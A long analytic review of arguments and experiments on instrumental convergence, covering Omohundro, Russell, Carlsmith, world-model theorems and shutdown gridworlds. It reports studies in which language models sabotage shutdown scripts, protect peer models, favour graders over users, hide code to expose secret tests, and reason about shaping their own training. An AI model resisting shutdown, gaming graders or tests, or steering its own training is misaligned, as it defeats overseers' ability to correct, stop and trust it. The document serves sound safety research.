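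Clark's argument needs no counting, so neither Dreamland nor the objection to permutations affects it. It does assume that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in people correcting it. An agent that is unsure what it should be doing may welcome being stopped, because the interruption is evidence that it was making a mistake. Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. A system might want to finish counting the sand and still allow someone to switch it off, because the drawbacks of resisting outweighed the benefits or because it also cared about obeying.

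Clark requires the agent to be competent at reasoning about its own goals and about the people who could override them, which is a particular kind of breadth. A program that doesn't represent its off switch can lose just as much when someone uses the switch, but the loss can't influence what the program does beforehand.

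## What an agent must represent before it seeks power

The best-known illustration of instrumental convergence is a robot that plays chess. In a March 2008 talk to AI researchers, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Stephen Omohundro warned that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Yet chess engines have played better than any human for decades, and none has tried to stop its owner from closing the program.

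*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro applies the same logic to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. He was more cautious in his 2008 talk, which covered "sufficiently powerful" systems. One step in that talk assumed a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions", which a chess engine has only for chess moves.

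### What the chess robot needs

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. To use invented numbers, suppose it plays 10 games a day for 100 days and wins nine of them each day, for a total of 900 wins. There is a 20 percent chance that its owner will unplug it for good after the first day. If the robot simply plays, it can expect

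$$0.8 \times 900 + 0.2 \times 9 = 721.8 \text{ wins.}$$

If it spends the first day making sure that nobody can unplug it, it plays for 99 days and wins 891 games. It therefore does better by protecting itself, but only if four things are in place:

- The robot needs an objective that extends over time. If it cared only about the game on the board, and the owner always let it finish, the games it might play tomorrow would be worth nothing to it.
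- It needs a model that includes the off switch and itself. A robot that doesn't represent the plug expects 900 wins from playing and 891 from wasting a day, so it plays.
- It needs actions that affect the switch. A robot that can only send chess moves may expect 721.8 wins and have no way to improve on that.
- It needs planning that connects the other three. It must choose actions by their predicted effect on its objective, or it could hold all these facts and never put them together.

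An ordinary chess engine has an objective that ends with the game, no model of anything beyond the board, and no actions except moves. It plans, but only within the game, and making it better at chess changes none of this.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes a similar point as an objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so extra computing power could never lead the program to look for options outside it. The post compares a program with wider options to a military drone that has learned chess, and says nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent. It treats this case as begging the question, but its description of the case accepts Omohundro's conclusion for any system whose options are wide enough.

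The post also expresses doubt that a completely general search space makes sense, because it would have to be infinite in many dimensions. Omohundro's robot needs only a search space that contains chess, a plug and a person who might pull it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

### Five systems compared

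The table applies the four requirements to systems of increasing breadth.

| System | Objective over time | Model of the switch and itself | Actions that affect the switch | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only in an observer's description | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Until the game ends | No | No | Within the game |
| Reinforcement learner in a small simulated world | Yes, if it values later rewards | If the designers include a switch | If the designers allow them | Yes, or training does the same job |
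| Language-model agent with tools | Usually until its task ends | Largely, from its training text | Depends on its tools and permissions | Yes, but not reliably |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Omohundro's bacteria would be close to the thermostat in this table, although they do protect themselves. Bacteria that moved away from harm left more descendants, so evolution produced the protective behavior without any bacterium representing its own death. Something similar can happen to a reinforcement learner that doesn't plan. If it sometimes blocks an off switch by accident and then collects more reward, training will strengthen the habit of blocking it. The habit extends only to switches like those in training, whereas an agent that plans could respond to a switch it had only read about.

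The language-model agent is the least clear case. Its training text describes servers, administrators, access permissions and shutdown commands, so it has most of the relevant facts. It must also recognize that it is a program running on one of those servers. An agent that can only write replies might still try to persuade someone to leave it on, and one that can run commands might edit the script that would stop it. A request to fix a bug gives the agent a reason to stay on until it fixes the bug, but an instruction to keep a website running gives it a reason to stay on indefinitely. The agent also plans to some degree when it edits code, runs the tests and tries something else after a failure. Researchers have since run experiments on whether agents in this position interfere with shutdown.

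Humans meet all four requirements, but many don't behave as Omohundro predicts. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that many people turn down high-powered careers and that few try to become more rational. A reader replied that giving up something useful for something valued in itself is no counterexample, just as spending money on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show a lack of interest in money. The reply is fair, but it also shows why the four requirements aren't enough to predict what an agent will do. An agent that meets them can see a reason to protect itself or gather resources, but its other goals may outweigh that reason.

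Armstrong and colleagues therefore split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They consider it nearly certain that AI systems of no special design could develop these drives. The claim that such systems very likely would develop them needs further assumptions, for example that their goals are much simpler than human morality and so contain little that opposes the drives.

### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell makes the same case with a robot sent out for coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he argues that the robot wants to survive because it can't bring the coffee if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or because people put it there.

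In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected this reasoning. According to the article's subtitle, AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence, like horns, does not itself create a drive to dominate. On their view, a machine would want to survive or dominate only if people built that drive into it.

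In the online exchange that followed, which a forum post preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell answered with a Markov decision process. The robot's only reward comes from delivering coffee. A person may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Let $p$ be the probability that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and $\gamma$ the discount for a delay of one step, in case pressing the button takes time. The rest of the trip is the same either way, so pressing the button is better when

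$$\gamma > 1 - p.$$

If delay does not reduce the reward, so that $\gamma = 1$, the robot should press the button for any risk $p$ above zero, which is the case Russell describes. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it should press only when the risk exceeds 1 percent. The calculation includes no survival instinct, but Russell put the person, the switch and the button into the robot's world and gave it an action that affects them. A coffee robot that represented only the route to the café would never press the button, because the button would not be part of its world.

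Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

In his own replies, LeCun mostly accepts the inference and tries to limit its effects. He wrote that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee, conceding that the robot would have one until then. He also said that designers would be foolish not to include safeguards in the objective, and that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives. Russell's model supports these last two points. With no penalty for delay and coffee worth 1, pressing the button gains the robot only $p$. If the risk $p$ is 1 percent, any penalty above 0.01 for disabling a person is enough to stop it.

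However, the penalty works only for the actions it covers, so a robot penalized for disabling people could still lock the door behind it or hide its switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective. LeCun answered that people can add new terms when problems appear, as Facebook did when it stopped maximizing clicks. Russell said the same example showed that a company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, summed up the dispute as whether people can handle misaligned goals. Neither side's answer depends on whether the robot is generally intelligent.

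As evidence that subgoals are weak, LeCun cites orangutans, which don't live in groups and show no urge to dominate. But a solitary animal gains little from dominating others, so its lack of interest doesn't show how it would treat a subgoal that was useful to it. LeCun has also proposed a design for autonomous machines with built-in motives, which he calls the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that several of these motives work directly against human control.

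Russell's preferred solution is to leave the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Carrying out the plan regardless has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If the owner knows which case is real and will use the switch in the bad one, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working. To recognize that reason, it has to represent more than Russell's first robot does, including what people want and why they might press the switch. A broader model can therefore remove an incentive to resist being switched off as well as create one.

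### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous system are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and they don't rely on the word "intelligence". In a footnote, he says that "more intelligent" means only better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and he invites readers who dislike the word to substitute those abilities.

Agentic planning covers the chess robot's planning and its objective. Strategic awareness covers its model, but the system must represent far more than a plug, including how people and institutions respond when something gains power over them. Advanced capability affects whether a system that sought power could get enough to threaten everyone, so a system could protect its own switch without advanced capability.

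Carlsmith leaves the other parts of the list open. He doesn't assume that a system has long-term objectives, that it keeps pursuing any goal after finishing a task, or that it has particular opportunities for action. He allows that a system that only answers questions may count as an agent. A system could therefore meet all three conditions and still have little reason to protect itself, if its objective lasted only an afternoon, or little opportunity to do so, if it had no access to its off switch.

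The conditions also put few constraints on how the system works inside. It must be close enough to a planner that people can predict its behavior by treating it as one. Such a system could consist of many smaller parts, none of which plans. Unlike Omohundro, Carlsmith doesn't require the system to maximize expected utility.

Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will turn themselves into expected-utility maximizers, because others can exploit any system that isn't one. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and waste fuel. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people do fairly well despite such inconsistencies, and that an agent might refuse the change for fear of losing values it couldn't recover. The chess robot only has to prefer 891 wins to 721.8 to see a reason to guard its plug, so the example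 doesn't depend on this part of Omohundro's theory.

Carlsmith says that a text predictor with a sophisticated model of the world wouldn't have strategic awareness unless it used that model to make its plans. Self-driving cars, as he understood them in 2021, do plan, but they use a simple map for the route and short-term predictions of other traffic, neither of which would let them work out what more computing power could do for them.

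A strategically aware system could be bad at poetry, cooking and chess, but it would need to represent what administrators do when a program misbehaves, how money buys computing power, and which computers it can reach. These topics are a small share of what a person can think about, but far more than any chess engine represents.

### Whether competence brings a model with it

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, implies that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't be good at a wide enough variety of goals without a world model. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, where each is the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

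They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it is possible to get from every state to every other. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and it may offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series. The agent has to be competent, meaning that on every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then construct an estimate of each probability $p$, with an error of at most

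$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

In the proof, the agent places bets. For example, a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can press a red button, which commits it to getting at most $k$ openings in its next 100 pulls, or a blue button, which commits it to getting more than $k$. A competent agent will choose blue when $k$ is small and red when $k$ is large. If an ideal agent chooses blue for $k=29$ and red for $k=30$, the lever works about 30 percent of the time. An observer who knew nothing about the lever could learn this from the agent's choices, so the agent's policy must contain the information, however the agent is designed.

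The proof requires the agent to be competent on only a small set of such goals. Richens and colleagues tested the method on trained agents that violated the proof's assumptions, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

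*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering just two alternatives are enough. The extension to partly observed environments is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

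An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behavior, even if it is optimal, so it may never have learned them. Multi-step goals force an agent to learn how its world works, and Omohundro's argument also needs an objective that extends over time.

Even so, the theorem doesn't imply that a competent agent represents its own off switch. The model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, which for a chess engine is the board. The agent may also miss rare events within that environment. If the chance that someone unplugs it is one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so the agent could treat the chance as zero.

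The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because the proof assumes that the agent can always get from one state to any other, and a permanently shut-down agent can't. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan, only that its policy encodes one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and Carlsmith's well-informed text predictor fails to qualify for the same reason.

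### Breadth from training and breadth from learning

LeCun now criticizes language models for lacking the kind of model the theorem describes. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system with such a model can search for actions that lead to a desired state, even in a situation it has never faced. He says a pure language model needs training for every situation it may encounter, but its training will always miss some questions, and on those a system that looked amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

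Even if LeCun is right that language models get their breadth from coverage and would be poor at extending it on their own, an agent can represent an off switch however it learned about it. For example, two agents might manage a company's servers. One has absorbed thousands of manuals and knows what a scheduled shutdown command does. The other has seen no manuals but learns what the command does in two tries on a spare machine. Chollet's formula would rate the second agent's learning far higher, but once both know what the command does, either can plan around it. The $m/(m+1)$ share in the shutdown theorem also depends only on how many alternatives an agent represents, however it learned of them. Carlsmith accordingly doesn't assume that a dangerous system can learn while in use.

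In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes answers the neuroscientist's argument that no single system could fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture materials and chat about someone's grandmother. Richards relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out a learning algorithm that beats all others on every possible task. LeCun uses the same theorem to argue that no intelligence is completely general.

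Byrnes replies that Richards is picturing an AI that folds proteins, like DeepMind's AlphaFold. If the kind of AI that worries Byrnes didn't know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold, or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the literature and set about inventing it. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but finding out what kind of system would do each job, and then getting or building one, takes much the same skills. Byrnes says he uses "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", so the no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out what he has in mind.

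AlphaFold can be superhuman at predicting protein structures and still represent nothing but molecules. An AI that decides to download AlphaFold as a tool already treats something outside its task as a means to it. Byrnes imagines an AI designing a better solar cell that notices it would progress faster with more computing power, considers renting some, realizes it needs money, and wonders about stealing it. Each of these thoughts involves the same means-end reasoning as the decision to download AlphaFold.

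Byrnes's example combines two abilities, though. Inventing AlphaFold would require a system to solve problems that nobody had solved, and learning efficiency would help a great deal with that. Downloading it requires knowing that it exists, where to find it and how to run it, which a system can learn from training text. A reader of his post noted in 2022 that a biologist could already learn from a language model which program to use and how to start it, and that the model only lacked the ability to run the program. Agents with tools can now do that too.

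Learning efficiency matters more when the relevant facts aren't in any training data. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn a good model in advance has to learn some things as it goes, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with its surroundings. Suppose a company installs a new emergency shutoff and describes it in a memo. An agent that can read the memo can find out what the shutoff does without any unusual ability to learn. If the company writes nothing down, the agent has to find out by testing. An agent that needed a thousand attempts would probably never get them, since an early mistake could trigger the shutoff.

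## Experiments on power-seeking in narrow and broad AI systems

An agent can meet the conditions for wanting to avoid shutdown in a very small world or a very large one, and researchers have looked for power-seeking in both. Their experiments record behavior far less serious than the disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument, such as a system disabling its off switch, gathering influence in a story, or trying to satisfy the program that grades it instead of the person who gave it the task.

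### Learners that know only a game

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of small grid games for reinforcement learning agents, one of which includes an off switch. To reach its goal, the agent must cross a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the game ends. A button off to one side disables the interruption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, the direct route takes 10 steps, and an interrupted agent ends up with 0. With a 50% chance of interruption, the direct route earns 0.5 × 40 = 20 points on average. A detour to the button adds 6 steps but makes reaching the goal certain, so it earns 34 points, and an agent that maximizes points will press the button. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can also sometimes do better by getting itself switched off, as it would if continuing made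 it lose more points than it earned. They want an agent that neither seeks interruptions nor avoids them.

Some learners don't respond to the incentive to avoid interruption when the interruption overrides the agent's moves instead of freezing it in place. Many algorithms estimate the value of a position from how well things went afterward, interruptions included, so they learn to avoid being interrupted. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the best move available at that position, whatever the agent actually did next. Interruptions of this kind don't lower its estimates, so it gains nothing by pressing the button. Two learners with the same skill and breadth can therefore respond differently to the same switch because of a detail in how they learn.

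A gridworld agent isn't trained on human text, so imitation of people can't explain its behavior. But its designers put the switch, the button and the lost points into a world of a few dozen squares, which left the agent much less to work out for itself.

Text games allow a wider range of behavior. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of interactive stories in which an agent picks actions from a menu and earns points for reaching goals. Annotations record how much power each choice brings. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the benchmark's 30 test games, gives the formula:

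$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{wellb.}} + E_{\text{infl.}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $k$ is the number of playthroughs. The four terms add up the physical energy, money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence that the agent's choices bring in each playthrough. An agent that gains 3 units of money and 2 of influence in one playthrough, and 1 unit of money in a second, scores (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. This score measures what the agent gains, whereas power in the theorems measures what an agent could achieve from its position.

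Pan and colleagues compared a reinforcement learner, trained to collect points in the games, with language models such as GPT-4, using an agent that chose at random as the baseline. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that reinforcement learners without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often, which in the benchmark includes seeking power. GPT-4 also had to trade success against ethics. It knew far more about money and politics than the reinforcement learner, so knowledge of the world didn't decide the ranking. Training for points is a more likely cause.

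Another possible explanation is that the stories' human writers tended to reward ambition, so a learner that maximizes points would pick the ambitious options without representing power at all. Like Omohundro's bacteria, it may act as if it wanted something that plays no part in its reasoning.

Language models have since played the off-switch game. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models Leike's grids as text. The prompts named the agent's symbol and the available moves but not the game's aim or rewards. The agent sees one score, and a hidden second score tracks whether it behaved safely. These are the averages over 100 episodes of the off-switch game, where the best possible hidden score is about 40.

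| Model | Hidden safety score | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 |

Çağatan and Zhao read the games played by the thinking version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up." So although the model seems almost perfectly safe, its record isn't evidence that it accepts shutdown. The low scores aren't evidence of resistance either. An agent loses a point for each step in Leike's original game, and these episodes stopped after 50 steps, so an agent that wandered until time ran out would score about as badly as GPT-4.1-mini. Breadth didn't help, because it has to include knowledge relevant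 to the task. A model that knows a great deal about servers may fail to recognize a switch that appears as the letter I in a grid.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, tested language models in a setting the models understand better. A model works through a series of simple questions on a computer, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it is told that the next use of the command will run a script that shuts it down. The model counts as resisting shutdown if it still answers later questions.

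*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task. How often they did so varied greatly between models.

Resistance also varied with the wording of the shutdown instruction, which served as the main control. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's first account of the tests, lists a graded series of instructions. A mild version asks the model to please allow the shutdown, a firmer one says that it must, and the strictest adds that this takes priority over "literally any other instruction." Clearer wording reduced resistance in most models but did not eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged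 the shutdown under the strict wording, and that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent. Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally set rules, than in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a simpler explanation. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. Gemini stopped resisting once the team stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown came first. In a version with no competing task, models complied every time.

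This rules out one reading of the tests, that Gemini has survival as a goal in itself. But it doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a goal. Gemini kept the machine running because the task was unfinished, and Russell's coffee robot would disable its off switch for the same reason. The result bears more on how strong such subgoals are. LeCun predicted that they would be much weaker drives than built-in objectives, and one clear sentence was enough to override Gemini's subgoal.

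Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain by ambiguous instructions, because the model resisted shutdown more often when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else than when it wasn't. Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers considered a drive to survive and ambiguous instructions as explanations, and thought these "can't be the whole explanation." One possibility is that Grok 4's training rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that no instruction in the prompt could override that tendency, which would make the behavior more a learned habit than a calculation.

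Grok 4 is also only one of thirteen models, and according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), most of the results for the other twelve could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper separates three claims: some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations, some future ones will, and some future ones will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's trials support the first claim directly and the second to some degree. The third requires an argument about capability and motive, which a test using a list of simple questions cannot provide.

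A study from the University of California found that models acted to protect other models as well as themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the behavior, which the researchers call "peer preservation," became more common when a model knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect their families and even strangers, or that they may have a broader aversion to harming other agents.

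Instrumental convergence explains this result poorly. A model pursuing a task usually gains nothing from another model's survival, unless that model helps with the task. If a language model can learn to protect others by imitating people, it could have learned to protect itself the same way.

### Working for the grader

Reward-seeking is another kind of convergent behavior, and experiments on it control for imitation better than the shutdown tests do. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each of a model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Satisfying the grader is useful in almost any training task, just as money is useful for almost any human project. The definition covers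 both models that value high scores for their own sake and models that use them to protect some other goal.

If the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that serves the user. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to train one copy of each model to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

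The models were checkpoints, saved at different stages, from a run that trained o3 for capability without any safety training.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. Each copy of the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader would reward, against the stated wishes of the company's leadership, so neither simply preferred honesty or finishing.

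Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. Reinforcement learning had made the models more attentive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

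Imitation explains these results poorly. The documents describe what each authority rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the models had no behavior to copy. The early and late checkpoints come from the same run and had been trained on the same human writing beforehand, so that writing can't explain the change between them. However, the invented documents had side effects. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before training on any documents, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others.

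In a second experiment, they compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, and the cheating version shifted 86.

Models also pay attention to graders without any invented documents. On tests designed to elicit this behavior, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request after seeing data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, by the AI evaluation organization METR. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and METR recorded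 the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model with that testing setup.

### Why varied training favors general strategies

Reward-seeking may become more common as training becomes broader. Højmark and colleagues expect this because tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common than others, and tested it across training pipelines and models. The hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge comes from *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model.

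An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or with the general strategy of figuring out what the grader rewards. Each round of training takes place in one environment and makes every strategy that works there 1 percent more common. The general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick.

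If all 1,000 rounds take place in one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds are spread over 100 environments, each trick gets only 10 of them and grows by about 10 percent. The general strategy grows in every round, by a factor of about 21,000 in total, and ends up 19 times as common as any trick. With $T$ rounds spread evenly over $N$ environments, and a general strategy that starts with a frequency of $\varepsilon$ relative to each trick, it overtakes the tricks when

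$$\varepsilon \times 1.01^{\,T(1-1/N)} > 1.$$

With 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$, four environments are enough. If the general strategy starts out ten times rarer, 14 are needed. *Physics of RL* has the same kind of trade-off, in which reward-seeking that starts out rarer needs more varied training before it dominates.

Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it reasons that it should, but training can produce power-seeking without such reasoning. It selects whatever helps in many environments, and the selection is stronger when there are more of them. This route to power-seeking therefore depends on the breadth of training, not on how quickly the system learns.

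The argument doesn't single out reward-seeking, because honestly doing what the user asked also works almost everywhere. With accurate graders, a model that always did so would get nearly as much reward as one that studied its grader. The reward-seeker does better only where a grader makes mistakes. How strongly varied training pushes a model toward reward-seeking therefore depends on how often graders reward something nobody wanted, which developers can reduce, though probably not to zero.

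*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo, describes something closer to the goal preservation that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. Z.ai's model reasoned that its present actions might become training data and strengthen similar actions later, although nobody had asked it to think about this and the environments didn't mention training. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be and let that affect what it did.

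A model that cares about its future goals and believes it is in training could pretend to share its developers' aims so that training does not change its own. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this behavior developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about o3. Højmark and Newman say only that the reasoning occurs occasionally, and they found it by reading transcripts, without a comparison group. Models are also trained on a good deal of writing about AI systems that fake good behavior during training, some of it by safety researchers, so GLM-5.3 may be repeating an idea from that writing. Even so, a model that acted on the idea would affect its own training.

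### Do inefficient learners show the same behavior?

If convergent behavior required efficient learning, it should be rare in systems that learn slowly. The best available measure of learning efficiency is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's test that counts moves in unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in 2026, every leading system it tested scored below 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent.

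Scores have since risen quickly. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2 percent. By late November, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The systems in the experiments are mostly older, and few have scores of their own.

| System | What the experiment found | ARC-AGI-3 score, same or related model |
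|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials | Grok 4.5: 0.32%; Grok 4.7: 10.05% |
| GPT-5 | Sometimes resisted shutdown | GPT-5.6: 7.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest cheating rate METR had detected with its setup | GPT-5.6: 7.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sometimes resisted, but not when the prompt put shutdown first | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 35.00% |
| o3, late checkpoint | Broke a promise in 87% or 9% of trials, depending on its belief about the grader | None |
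| gpt-oss-120b | Shifted toward the grader by 33 points, or 86 after training to cheat | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Occasionally reasoned about its own training | None |

Systems that learn inefficiently do show convergent behavior. The strongest single case is GPT-5.6, because the same family of models both cheated and scored low. Grok 4 has no score, but it would almost certainly have scored close to zero, since the later Grok 4.5 got 0.32 percent and every leading system at the launch was below 1 percent. Grok 4 nevertheless found a way around a shutdown script in almost every trial.

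These results are compatible because the tests require different abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out language and specialized knowledge and, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, "isolate abstract reasoning." Palisade's test depends on such knowledge, because a model has to know what a script is, how to change one and what happens to a program when its machine shuts down. The model learned all that from text before the test began, and the rest was in the message about the shutdown, so it had nothing to discover by trial and error.

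There is also one observation of a broad system, GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's tests, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports no evidence that, when the model could write and run its own code, it tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the code ran. This is weak evidence that very efficient learning doesn't by itself lead a system to seek more access, because the model could solve nearly all the games from inside the sandbox and had little to gain by leaving.

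### What confounds the comparison

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the software also kept its hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-5.6 might have scored higher than 7.78 percent with similar help, so part of the apparent gap between inefficient and efficient learners may reflect how well the software manages each model's memory. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

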